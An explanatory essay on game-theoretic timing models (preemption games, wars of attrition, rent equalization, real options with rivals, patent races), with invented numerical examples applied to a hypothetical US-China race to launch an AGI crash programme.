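# Preemption games and wars of attrition when rivals disagree about when the payoff will arrive

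## What is a timing game?

In a timing game, each player decides only when to take a single step that is hard to reverse. Firms play one when they decide when to enter a market or adopt a new machine. Two animals play one when they compete for a carcass until one gives up. Game theorists sort most timing games into two kinds. In a preemption game, the first player to move gets a higher payoff than the second, so each has a reason to move early. In a war of attrition, the second mover does better, so each player endures the losses from waiting in the hope that the other will move first.

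The theory has roots in war and biology. According to *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008), the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, started the systematic study of duels with a conference in 1949, and the biologist John Maynard Smith first formalised the war of attrition in 1974. Economists later applied both ideas to competing firms.

The same theory is relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though exact definitions vary. The United States and China could each launch a crash programme to reach AGI, and they may disagree about when it will arrive. The question is then which of them would move first, when, and at what risk.

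### The leader's payoff and the follower's payoff

Suppose two rival states can each launch a costly crash programme now or later. The state that launches first is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader payoff, L(t), is what a state gets if it launches first at date t. The follower payoff, F(t), is what it gets if its rival launches first at date t. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) set up their game in these terms in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*.

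In the models in Riedel and Steg's *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014), the follower can still choose when to enter after the leader has entered, and F(t) is the value of making that choice as well as possible. For example, a state whose rival has launched might launch at once, wait and copy, or stay out, and F(t) is the value of the best of these options.

The table gives invented payoffs for two contests. In one, the leader keeps the whole prize for some years. In the other, the follower can cheaply copy what the leader paid to discover.

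| Year of first launch | Leader enjoys the prize alone: L | Leader enjoys the prize alone: F | Follower copies cheaply: L | Follower copies cheaply: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 6 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 55 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 |

Where the leader enjoys the prize alone, an immediate launch loses 20 because the technology is immature and the programme is expensive. L rises to 50 in year 4, then falls as the prize gets further away. F rises gradually, since a leader that starts later has less time alone with the prize. Year 4 is the preferred date, when a state would launch if no rival could launch before it. Year 2 is the preemption date, the earliest at which a state does at least as well by leading as by following. Between years 2 and 8, L is greater than F, and the two states are in a preemption game.

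Where copying is cheap, both curves fall, with F always 30 above L. Each state therefore wants the other to go first, so the contest is a war of attrition.

The sign of L minus F is the main test, but it is not enough to identify a war of attrition. In year 1 of the preemption example, L is also below F, yet neither state is in a war of attrition, because L is still rising and a state loses nothing by waiting. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson therefore require both that F exceed L and that L fall over time.

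### Waiting and what it costs

Payoffs in the future count for less than payoffs today, and discounting puts a number on the difference. At 5 per cent a year, a prize of 100 that arrives in three years is worth about 86 now, and the same prize in ten years about 61. Two states that agree entirely on the size of a prize will still value a programme differently if they disagree about the date. (The payoffs in the table are already in today's values.)

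An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither player would gain by changing only its own. Suppose that in the preemption example both states plan to launch in year 4. A state that launched a week early would get almost 50 and leave its rival with about 30, so these plans are not an equilibrium. The rival can reason the same way and launch earlier still, until the first launch is in year 2, when leading and following both yield 25. The threat of preemption thus drives the leader's payoff down to the follower's, a result economists call rent equalization.

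That reasoning assumes that each state can watch the other and react. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson call such games "noisy", as opposed to "silent" games, in which each player commits to a date at the outset without seeing what the other does. The difference affects payoffs. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) reviews Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model, in which firms must fix their adoption dates in advance and the first mover keeps its higher payoff. A programme in a hidden laboratory makes the contest more silent than one that needs data centres large enough for satellites to photograph.

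The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a rival that has not launched has a 20 per cent chance of launching each year, the chance that it is still waiting after two years is 64 per cent. Players in a war of attrition decide whether to keep waiting based on their estimate of the rival's hazard rate. In the cheap-copying example, a year's delay reduces a state's payoff by 2.5 and a launch by the rival is worth 30 to it, so the state roughly breaks even by waiting if it believes the rival has a one-in-twelve chance of launching each year.

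A step is irreversible to the extent that a player cannot recover what it spent. A state that spends 84 on a facility risks only 4 if it can resell the facility for 80, but all 84 if nobody would buy it. When the outcome is also uncertain and the player will learn more by waiting, being able to take the step later has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

Jinhua Zhao, then an economist at Iowa State University, gives an example. A project costs $84 and will yield either $5 or $15 a year forever, with even odds. At a 10 per cent discount rate, the average yield of $10 is worth $100, so investing now has an expected gain of $16. An investor who waits a year learns the yield, then invests only if it is high, for a gain of $66. Half of $66, discounted by one year, is $30, so waiting is worth much more than investing now. McDonald and Siegel, in their work on the value of waiting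 to invest, pointed out that the ordinary rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves this out. But if a rival has an even chance of taking the project during that year, waiting is worth only $15, a little less than investing at once.

### Hoppe's classification

Hoppe's survey covers models of when firms adopt a new technology. It sorts them by whether the firms know when the technology will arrive and what it will be worth, and by whether one firm's adoption changes another's profits.

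When the value is uncertain and rivals do not matter, firms typically delay. In a 1982 model by Richard Jensen, a firm receives good and bad signals about a machine, updates its estimate of the probability that the machine will be profitable, and buys once that estimate passes a threshold. When the value is certain and rivals do matter, the outcome depends on whether the first adopter or a later one gains more. A temporary monopoly for the first adopter leads to preemption, but a later adopter can do better if quality keeps improving and the research behind it is expensive. Models with neither uncertainty nor rivalry explain delay by other factors, such as an expected fall in equipment prices.

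A contest over AGI involves both uncertainty and rivalry, and the kind of game is least settled in models that have both. In a model that Hoppe published in 2000, the first adoption shows everyone whether the technology works. The firms race if success is likely enough, but below a critical probability each would rather let the other adopt first, and the race becomes a waiting game. A small drop in the probability of success from just above that critical value to just below it makes both firms better off, because they stop wasting the value of the prize in a race to be first.

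The market evidence that Hoppe collects does not consistently favour either kind of game. David Genesove studied US daily newspapers that bought offset presses between 1964 and 1967. A paper whose only rival had closed was less likely to adopt, which suggests that having a rival had been a reason to hurry. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 markets, including pioneers that had failed, and found that almost half of the pioneers had not survived and that late movers did better on average. An analyst therefore has to argue for a first-mover advantage case by case. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the AGI race as a preemption game by assuming that the second mover gets almost nothing, and the model's conclusions depend heavily on that assumption.

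### When one kind of game turns into the other

A single contest can also change between a war of attrition and a preemption game over time. In *Quick or Persistent?*, Steg and Thijssen (2015) describe two coffee shops in one town that run the same sort of franchise and compete away each other's profits. Either can pay to switch to a different franchise. If only one switches, both become local monopolists, but only the shop that switched has paid for it. While the two franchises are about equally profitable, each shop therefore waits for the other to switch. If the new franchise becomes much more profitable than the old one, L rises above F and both shops try to switch first.

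Demand in the model moves at random, so the shops can enter a war of attrition, leave it, and then enter a preemption race. In the deterministic version, one shop is certain to give in before the race begins. With random demand, there is always some chance that both are still holding out when it begins, and in the simulations many paths reach the preemption stage through attrition. Two rivals that both hold back today may not yet have reached the point where L exceeds F, so their waiting is weak evidence that they will never race.

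With many players, the shift from waiting to rushing can be abrupt. Park and Smith imagine a radio station that gives concert tickets to the seventy-seventh caller. Waiting by the phone is tedious, so at first people call a few at a time, each hoping that others will use up the early places. Then a crowd calls all at once, earlier than the best moment to call, because everyone wants to get in just ahead of the crowd.

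Some timing games are neither preemption games nor wars of attrition. In *A Reverse War of Attrition*, Stańczak and Struski (2026) study players who earn money while they wait but are penalized for being last. Their main example is two shops selling old stock at old prices after wholesale costs have risen. The old stock makes waiting profitable, but it runs down, which limits how long either shop can wait.

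### Preempting a rival and attacking one

In a timing game, a player preempts a rival by reaching a prize first, which need not involve violence. Strategists also call one kind of attack "preemptive" and another "preventive". The two differ in law and in motive, and RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes them clearly.

A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes that its enemy is about to strike and that it is better to strike first than second. The standard case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack is aimed at a more distant threat. The attacker would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift in the enemy's favour. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, was preventive, and so was the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Under international law, a truly preemptive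 attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 blurred the distinction by using "preemption" for both.

A crash programme for AGI would preempt a rival only in the timing-game sense. But it could give the rival a motive for a preventive attack if the rival thought the programme's success would leave it much weaker. The motive also depends on timing, since a state that expects the balance to shift in two years has more reason to consider a strike than one that expects the programme to produce nothing for twenty. Even a large military advantage may not lead a state to strike first. RAND notes that Israel chose not to strike Egypt first in October 1973 because of the political consequences.

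### Why rivals differ over timing

One state may launch while another holds back for any of three reasons, and from outside the behaviour looks the same.

The rivals may hold private information. For example, one side's laboratories may have seen results that the other's have not, or one side may not know how capable the other is. Private information can delay or hasten action. Hoppe reports a 1992 model by Ken Hendricks in which uncertainty about a rival's capabilities slows the first adoption. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes players who can each study a risky step privately before taking it. If the cost of studying is low enough, players who fear preemption and start out fairly optimistic study less and take the risky step immediately over a wider range of beliefs.

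Rivals may also differ in how much they lose by waiting, even if they agree about the future. Two states could both expect AGI in year 5 and agree on the odds, while one loses 10 for every year of delay and the other loses 2, perhaps because the first has an election coming or an economy that needs the boost.

Rivals may also disagree because they have differing priors. A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence. Rivals with differing priors can disagree even when each knows the other's view and neither is hiding anything. *Slow persuasion* (2019) gives an example in which a government planner assigns a claim a probability of one half and the public assigns it one fifth, and suggests that disputes over climate policy may have this form. Most economic models rule this out by assuming, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz observe, that all the players share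 the "same model of the world" and differ only in what they have seen of it. Lasting open disagreement is then impossible. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* recalls Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if people start from the same prior, and their current opinions are common knowledge among them, those opinions must be the same even if their private information differs.

If both governments shared all their evidence, a disagreement that came from private information would disappear, but one that came from different priors could remain, with each side thinking the other mistaken. Exchanging intelligence or setting up a hotline between scientists could therefore resolve some disagreements about AGI but not others.

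In the worked examples, State A expects the payoff sooner than State B does. Each knows what the other thinks, but neither changes its mind as a result. A and B therefore draw different curves for L and F. B may expect a loss from launching on the date when A thinks L peaks, and A knows this. The game can be used to work out what A should do if it thinks B expects the payoff too late, and what B should do if it thinks A expects it too early. Determining whether Washington and Beijing disagree in this way requires evidence from outside the game.

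## Why does racing to be first use up the gain from being first?

Economists derived rent equalization from a firm's choice of when to buy a new machine that is getting cheaper. Waiting saves money on the machine but gives up the extra profit the firm could earn by using it sooner. Two models of this choice, published four years apart, give opposite results about the reward for going first. They differ in whether a firm can change its plans after seeing its rival move.

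### When firms fix their dates in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered an industry of two firms that learn of a cost-reducing innovation and must each decide when to adopt it. In the version Hoppe sets out, adoption by one firm reduces the other's profit, and the first adopter gains more from adopting than the second. The cost of adopting falls over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each firm commits to an adoption date at the outset.

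In an invented example, each firm earns 10 a year with its old machines. A sole adopter earns 16, while its rival's profit drops to 6. Once both have adopted, each earns 10.5. Adopting adds 6 a year to the first firm's profit and 4.5 to the second's. The machine costs 150 at the start, its price falls at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Each firm waits until the saving from further delay no longer covers the profit it gives up, and the firm with more to gain reaches that point sooner. The first adopts after 9.2 years and the second after 10.6. In present value, with all profits counted from the start, the leader gets 196 and the follower 192.

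The follower would rather be the leader, but it cannot gain by adopting first, so the leader keeps its advantage. If the follower moved its date to a month before the leader's, the leader would still adopt on the date it had committed to, and the follower would have paid more for the machine to be its only user for one month.

In a companion article, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Reinganum showed that firms adopt an innovation one after another in this way even though they are identical and know exactly what it is worth. Their adoption dates differ only because of strategic behavior, and the dates stay spread out even with infinitely many firms.

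### When firms can react

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) drops the assumption that firms commit to an adoption date. Its firms watch each other and can revise their plans at any moment. A firm that has lost the lead has no reason to keep to its old date, so it waits until the machine is cheap enough to suit a follower, which in the invented example is year 10.6. A firm that adopts a month before a rival that planned to adopt in year 9.2 therefore has the machine to itself for almost a year and a half.

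The rest of the argument runs backwards from the end of the game:

1. Once one firm has adopted, the other faces an ordinary investment decision with no rival left to beat. It adopts at the follower's best date, or at once if that date has passed.
2. Both firms can foresee this, so the date of the first adoption settles both payoffs. This gives the two curves L(t) and F(t).
3. Whenever L exceeds F, the firm due to follow would gain by adopting just before its rival. As with the two states planning to launch in year 4, the first adoption therefore moves back to the preemption date, where getting ahead gains nothing.

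In the invented example, racing moves the first adoption from year 9.2 to about year 3.8, while the second stays at year 10.6. Each firm gets 176. The race lowers the leader's payoff by 20, even though the leader had been only about 4 better off than the follower. The loss is larger than that lead because earlier adoption also reduces the follower's payoff, F, by leaving the follower with reduced profits for almost seven years, and the leader's payoff has to fall to this lower F.

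### An invented race for a prize in year 5

The arithmetic is simpler when there is one prize and both sides agree on its date. Suppose State A and State B both expect AGI to pay off at T = 5 years. The state that launched first will then receive 120, and the other will receive 20 without a programme of its own, perhaps by copying. If the interest rate is r = 0.05 and launch costs fall at a rate of g = 0.20, the present value of the cost of launching at date t is 150 × exp(−(r+g)t). A programme needs at least a year to produce anything, so the last useful launch date is year 4.

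The payoffs in present value are:

L(t) = 120 × exp(−rT) − 150 × exp(−(r+g)t)

F(t) = 20 × exp(−rT)

| Launch date (years) | Launch cost | L | F | L − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | −56.5 | 15.6 | −72.1 |
| 1 | 116.8 | −23.4 | 15.6 | −38.9 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 2.5 | 15.6 | −13.1 |
| 2.62 | 77.9 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 22.6 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 55.2 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 22.7 |

The prize arrives in year 5 whenever the launch takes place, so an early launch brings only a higher bill. A state with no rival would wait until year 4, its preferred date, when leading is worth about 22.7 more than following. With a rival, the first launch comes when L equals F. Setting the two formulas equal gives the preemption date:

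t = [ln(150/100) + rT] / (r + g) = (0.405 + 0.25) / 0.25 ≈ 2.62

The 100 in the formula is the difference between the two prizes. Launching at year 2.62 costs 77.9, compared with 55.2 at year 4. The extra 22.7 equals what leading would have been worth in year 4, so launching about 16 months early reduces the gain from leading to zero.

Both states can foresee this, and both would do better by drawing lots for the right to launch in year 4. Each would then expect 26.9, the average of 38.3 and 15.6, compared with 15.6 from the race. But the loser would have an incentive to launch shortly before year 4, so the states would need a way to enforce the agreement. Hoppe similarly argues that rival firms may each end up worse off than if one of them could credibly promise not to preempt the other.

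Racing makes the two states' payoffs equal but doesn't necessarily reduce them to zero. In this example each state still gets 15.6, because the follower also receives a prize. If the follower received nothing, the preemption date would be earlier, at about year 1.9, and neither state would gain anything. In this model, Tan's assumption that the second mover in an AGI race gets almost nothing would therefore leave both states with almost no gain. If the two prizes differed by less than about 71, leading would not beat following at any date up to year 4, and neither state would race to be first.

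### Why both need not launch at once

Even if both states are equally willing to launch in year 2.62, it would be a mistake for both to do so. Suppose that two states that launch together share the prizes equally, at 70 each. After paying for its programme, each would have a net loss of 23.4.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. A state is willing to launch at the preemption date only if waiting would lose it the lead, so its rival must be ready to launch immediately afterwards. But continuous time has no "next moment" for the rival to launch in. Fudenberg and Tirole therefore treated each instant as though it contained an endless series of quick rounds, in which each player moves with some probability. Steg (2016) later proved, in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, that this fairly describes ordinary games with very short periods.

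The probability in each round has to leave the other player indifferent between moving and hesitating. Write M for the payoff to each when both move together, and p for the chance that the rival moves in a given round. A player that moves gets M with probability p and L otherwise, while one that hesitates will end up with F. Setting these equal gives:

p = (L − F) / (L − M)

At the preemption date, the leader's payoff L equals the follower's payoff F, so p, the probability that a player moves in a given round, is zero. Just after that date, p is very small. When periods are very short, there are so many rounds that one player still moves almost at once, but the chance that both move in the same round approaches zero. In the limit, each player leads with probability one half.

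This reassuring result holds only if the race starts at the preemption date. Suppose a treaty kept both states from launching until year 3 and then collapsed. By then p would be 0.18, and the chance that both launched together would be about one in ten. If the treaty collapsed in year 3.5, the chance would be about one in four. On average, each state would still get no more than the follower's 15.6, because the risk of a double launch would offset the benefit of the lower cost. The result also assumes very fast reactions. Governments that can authorise a programme only in an annual budget could react only once a year, so the risk of launching together would remain.

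Other economists avoid the problem by assumption. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) assumes that when several firms try to invest at the same instant, a random draw lets only one invest. The rest see the result and can reconsider before any time passes. This assumption is reasonable if a programme must first clear some visible hurdle, but less so if two governments can each sign an order without the other knowing.

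The 1985 paper also claimed slightly too much, because its assumptions do not guarantee that a preemption equilibrium exists in continuous time. Tsay (2012) showed this in *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology*, a comment with the same title as the original. A modeller needs further conditions to ensure that such an equilibrium exists, even if the set-up resembles Fudenberg and Tirole's.

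### When waiting together is also an equilibrium

Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can instead adopt late and at the same time, and neither will want to change its timing. This is also the best outcome that treats the two firms alike.

The invented firms from the start of this section are in that position. Once both have the new machine, each earns only 10.5 a year, compared with 10 before. Together they would do best to wait 21.6 years, until the machine costs almost nothing.

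| Outcome | First adoption (year) | Second adoption (year) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates fixed in advance | 9.2 | 10.6 | 196 | 192 |
| Preemption race | 3.8 | 10.6 | 176 | 176 |
| Late joint adoption | 21.6 | 21.6 | 203 | 203 |
| Neither ever adopts | – | – | 200 | 200 |

A firm that moves first before year 10.6 can get at most 196, less than the 203 it expects from waiting. After year 10.6 its rival would match it at once, so moving first would gain it no lead. Each firm's ability to respond quickly is enough to deter the other, so they need no agreement. But the preemption race is also an equilibrium of the same game. If each firm expects the other to rush, both rush, and both end up worse off than if nobody had invented the machine.

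This patience depends on what a temporary lead is worth. If a sole adopter earned 25 a year instead of 16, the best possible lead would be worth 220, and late joint adoption would no longer be an equilibrium. Steg also found equilibria that Fudenberg and Tirole had missed. In these, the firms plan to adopt together at a late date, but for some time beforehand each believes there is a small chance at any moment that the other will adopt. The risk of becoming the follower exactly offsets the benefit of waiting for a better moment to lead. The firms may reach the late date together, or one may adopt before then.

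Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler identify an assumption that rules out late joint adoption: a firm's payoff before it invests does not depend on how many others have invested. The firms in the invented example wait partly because each has a comfortable position that the other's adoption would damage. The states racing for the prize in year 5 have no such position to protect. If they launched together in year 4, each would lose 0.7, while a state that launched alone just beforehand would get about 38. Whether two real states could hold each other back as the firms do would depend on how much each values the world as it is and how long a lead would last.

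### More than two players, and other limits

With three or more players, preemption no longer has to equalize payoffs, as Fudenberg and Tirole themselves pointed out. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler showed that it still does for any number of firms under the same assumption that payoffs before investing are constant. Without that assumption, the contest among the firms that remain after the first move can end in more than one way, and equal payoffs are not assured.

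Even when firms have equal payoffs, a third player changes the timing. If second place is much better than third, firms race for it early, so whoever invests first will be alone for only a short time. Investing even earlier may not be worth the extra cost, in which case the first two firms invest together. In one of Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's examples, a firm earns 440 a year when it alone has invested, 300 when two have and 150 when three have, and the first two investments coincide. When the figure for two firms drops to 240, second place is less attractive, so the race for it starts later and the first firm invests before the second. Two rivals that launch together may therefore be reacting to a third, and their timing alone does not show that either has miscalculated.

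Racing also uses up less of the gain from being first when threats to preempt are expensive. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite a 1988 paper by Mills, who found that the leader can keep almost all of a monopolist's profit if a firm must invest in separate steps over time. An AGI programme looks more like this than like buying a machine, since a state has to build power supplies and data centres before it can train anything.

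Hendricks showed in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* that even when the gains from preemption are large, firms keep some of them if each has an arbitrarily small doubt about the other's ability to innovate. A capable firm that holds back looks like an incapable one, which gives its rival less reason to hurry. Hendricks also cites an experiment in which the outcome predicted by theory occurred in only 37 of 662 games. A model in which players think there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist, who will not move first, fitted the results very well. People playing for modest sums in a laboratory are a poor stand-in for governments, but the results suggest that step-by-step backward reasoning can break down when players are not certain that everyone else is following it.

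Models with repeated adoption give mixed results. In Riordan and Salant (1994), two firms can upgrade repeatedly. If they compete on price, one makes every upgrade, and the race reduces its discounted profit to zero. If they compete on quantity, this need not happen. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms add capacity in a growing market, and when demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both to invest at the socially best date. Hoppe reports that in a 1992 paper by Riordan, price and entry regulation may delay adoption by making preemption less profitable.

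### Head starts and leapfrogging

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, examines races in which one side starts ahead, unlike those discussed so far. In its first model, two firms pursue a patent, and each firm's chance of discovery on a given day rises with the time it has already spent on research. Research would be profitable for one firm alone, but both would expect to lose money if they continued until one succeeded. A firm that stops cannot return.

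Under these conditions the firm with a head start stays in and the other drops out immediately, even if the head start is only a day. Both firms would lose money at first, because they have little experience and discovery is unlikely. If both continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point where it could expect to break even by staying to the end, and from then on it would never leave. The follower, with slightly less experience, would still expect a loss, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the leader has no reason to give up earlier and the follower has no reason to start.

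The follower quits even though its chance of winning would be almost as good as the leader's. It could still win the patent by luck, but it could never become more likely to win than the leader. The outcome also depends on neither firm being able to commit to research regardless of what happens. If the follower could commit, the leader might quit instead.

Fudenberg and colleagues then allow the follower to overtake. In one version, research has two stages, and a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the patent. A firm that is behind can take the lead if it gets lucky and finishes the first stage first. Depending on costs and probabilities, the trailing firm may drop out at the start, compete for a limited time, or keep going unless the leader completes the first stage early enough. A small head start no longer decides the race, although a large one still can.

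In another version, each firm learns only after a delay how hard its rival has been working. In every period a firm can stop, advance one step cheaply, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps in one period cost 12. With no rival, a firm eight steps from the finish would go slowly, spend 40 and gain 60. If two firms are both eight steps from the finish, they both go at full speed. Each spends 48 for an even chance of winning 100, so each expects to gain only 2, and the race again uses up nearly all of the prize.

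If one firm is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. If it is one step behind, both firms randomise so that neither can predict what the other will do. For example, when the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, the follower quits with a probability of 86 per cent and otherwise sprints, hoping that the leader is going slowly. The leader sprints with a probability of 76 per cent and otherwise goes slowly. As the delay in observing the rival shrinks, the follower competes only at smaller gaps, until it drops out whenever it is behind at all.

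The effect of watching a rival therefore depends on the contest. When neither state has launched, monitoring lets each react to the other, which brings the first launch forward to the preemption date. Once one state is ahead, good monitoring lets it respond before its rival can catch up, so the rival may give up and the leader can slow down. Both stay in the race if a programme is secret, or if one unexpected breakthrough in the technology can cancel years of accumulated work.

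The patent models are less convincing about when a state would give up. A firm that drops out loses nothing further when its rival gets the patent. But a state that expected to be less secure once its rival had AGI would have a reason to continue, even with poor odds and at a financial loss.

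## How much is waiting worth when a rival can move first?

In the races described so far, every player knew what the prize was worth, and the main reason to wait was that moving would become cheaper. If the prize's value also changes unpredictably, waiting also has an option value, which Zhao's example measured for one year and one piece of news. Economists who study "real options", named after the financial option to buy a share, calculate this value for an investor who can wait indefinitely. *Real Options and Strategic Competition* (Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre, 2004) surveys the research that adds rivals to the problem.

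### The rule for a single investor

The standard treatment is *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. In its basic model, an investor can pay I at any time for a project worth V, and cannot undo the decision. V grows by α a year on average but also fluctuates at random. Its volatility, σ, measures the size of these fluctuations. If σ = 0.2, V typically moves by about 20 per cent in a year. The investor discounts future payoffs at an interest rate ρ, which has to be higher than α, because otherwise waiting would always be better than investing.

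Past movements in V reveal nothing about later ones, so the investor needs only a trigger, V*, and invests when V first reaches it. While V is below the trigger, this plan is worth:

(V* − I) × (V / V*)^b

The first factor is the profit on the day of investing. The second reduces that profit because V may take a long time to reach the trigger, or never get there. The exponent b determines how large the reduction is. If b = 2, a profit that arrives only when V doubles counts for a quarter of its face value. The formula for b is:

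b = 1/2 − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − 1/2)² + 2ρ/σ²]

A higher trigger brings a larger profit but makes the investor wait longer for it. Raising V* by a small amount increases the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/(V* − I) and shrinks the second at a rate of b/V*. At the best trigger the two rates are equal, which gives:

V* = b/(b − 1) × I

Suppose the project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, so investing now would gain nothing. With no growth, an interest rate of 4 per cent and volatility of 0.2, b is 2 and the best trigger is 200. The option to invest is then worth 25. A trigger of 150 would make it worth 22, and a trigger of 250 would make it worth 24.

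| Growth α | Interest rate ρ | Volatility σ | b | Trigger as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.1 | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 0 | 4% | 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 4% | 0.4 | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 0 | 8% | 0.2 | 2.56 | 1.64 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.2 | 1.41 | 3.41 |

Volatility raises the trigger because the investor benefits if V rises and need not invest if it falls. A higher interest rate lowers the trigger because delay costs more. Growth raises the trigger because the project will probably be worth more later. If growth in the last row were 3.9 per cent, almost as high as the interest rate, the trigger would be about 60 times the cost. With neither growth nor volatility, the trigger equals the cost, which is the ordinary rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs.

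### What a rival does to the trigger

Now suppose two firms can each pay 100 to enter a new market, and V is the value of having the market to oneself. Once both have entered, each firm's business is worth V/2. Growth, interest and volatility are as before, so b is 2.

The follower's problem is the single investor's problem with half the value. It enters when V/2 reaches 200, so when V reaches 400. The leader pays 100 and gets V, but loses half of it when the follower enters. The payoffs now depend on V instead of the date:

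F(V) = 100 × (V/400)²

L(V) = V − 100 − 200 × (V/400)²

| V | L | F | L − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12.5 | 6.3 | −18.8 |
| 133 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 200 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 87.5 | 56.3 | 31.3 |
| 400 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

A firm with no rival would enter when V reaches 200. With a rival, the threat of preemption brings the first entry forward to 133, where L equals F. The follower still waits until 400. When V is 133, the option to enter is worth 44 to a firm with no rival, but only 11 to each of two rivals. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* derives the same pattern for a general market-entry game and calls the range between the leader's and follower's thresholds the preemption region.

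Uncertainty still delays the leader, but by less than it would delay a firm with no rival. If volatility is 0.4, the leader enters when V reaches about 228, while a firm with no rival would wait for 373. The leader has some reason to wait because following is also worth something. If the follower got nothing, F would be zero and the first firm would enter as soon as V exceeded 100, however volatile V was. Tan assumes that the second mover in an AGI race gets almost nothing, which in this model would leave both states with almost no reason to wait for more information about what AGI is worth.

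### When both sides hold back

The two firms in this example cannot sustain a joint plan to wait. If both planned to wait until V reached 400, the plan would be worth the same to each firm as following, so either would gain by moving first whenever L exceeded F.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) shows that research can work differently. Two firms can each pay K to start a project aimed at the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates as V does, and the first firm to make the discovery takes all of it. Once started, a project succeeds at a constant hazard rate, h. The leader therefore has only a temporary advantage. If it has not made the discovery by the time the follower starts, the two firms are equally likely to win from then on.

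When one firm starts, the other's project is worth less because the leader may win first, which is a reason to wait for a more valuable patent. But waiting also becomes riskier, since the leader could make the discovery at any time and end the contest. This risk raises the follower's discount rate in the formula for b from the interest rate, r, to r + h, which raises b and lowers the multiple b/(b − 1). The follower therefore reacts faster than it would in the market-entry example. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the race because whoever breaks away starts the sprint.

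The table applies Weeds's formulas to invented numbers. Each project costs 100, the interest rate is 4 per cent, the patent's value has no growth trend, and a project has a hazard rate of 5 per cent a year.

| Value of the patent when | Volatility 0.2 | Volatility 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| a firm with no rival starts | 360 | 672 |
| the leader starts in a race | 220 | 322 |
| the follower starts in a race | 447 | 696 |
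| both start after the best joint delay | 560 | 1,045 |
| a single owner of both projects starts one | 365 | 735 |
| the same owner starts the other | 1,005 | 1,567 |

With volatility of 0.2, the joint delay is not an equilibrium. Suppose both firms planned to wait until the patent was worth 560. When its value reached 300, a firm that started then would expect to gain 36, compared with 29 from continuing to wait. The first firm would instead start at 220.

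With volatility of 0.4, waiting together is worth more than leading at every value below 1,045. At 322, where a race would begin, each firm expects 41 from racing and 55 from waiting. Both can therefore wait much longer than a firm with no rival, which would start at 672. When they do start, they start together, and a burst of research follows a long period with none.

The race is also an equilibrium, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Weeds treats joint delay as the more reasonable prediction, following their argument that players will settle on an equilibrium that is better for everyone. That argument is weaker for two governments that distrust each other, because a state that waits while its rival rushes does worse than if it had moved first.

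Both outcomes are inefficient for the two firms taken together. A single owner would start one project and keep the other in reserve until the patent was worth much more. Rivals that race start both projects too early, while rivals that wait start the first too late and then the second too early.

In Weeds's numerical results, joint delay is more likely when volatility and the interest rate are high and the hazard rate is low. A higher interest rate favours delay because postponing the project's cost saves more. When the hazard rate is very large, starting first is almost the same as winning, and the leader starts as soon as the project breaks even. A state that believes a crash programme would succeed within months is closer to this extreme than one that expects decades of work.

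The model also assumes that experience does not improve a project's chances. Weeds points out that if it did, the leader's advantage would be permanent and the incentive to preempt would be stronger. A shortage of skilled workers would have a similar effect, because the first firm to start could hire them before the second began. If research results leaked to the rival, each firm would have another reason to let the other start first.

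### What else decides between a race and a delay

The initial value can affect whether rivals invest together. Steven Grenadier's 1996 model concerns property developers who can each put up a building. As Weeds summarises it, they invest together only if demand is already high enough when the game begins, and even then not always at the best moment. In the market-entry example, if V is above 400 when the firms can first enter, neither can gain time alone in the market by leading, because its rival would follow at once. A sudden jump in the value of AGI could have the same effect on two states that had both been waiting.

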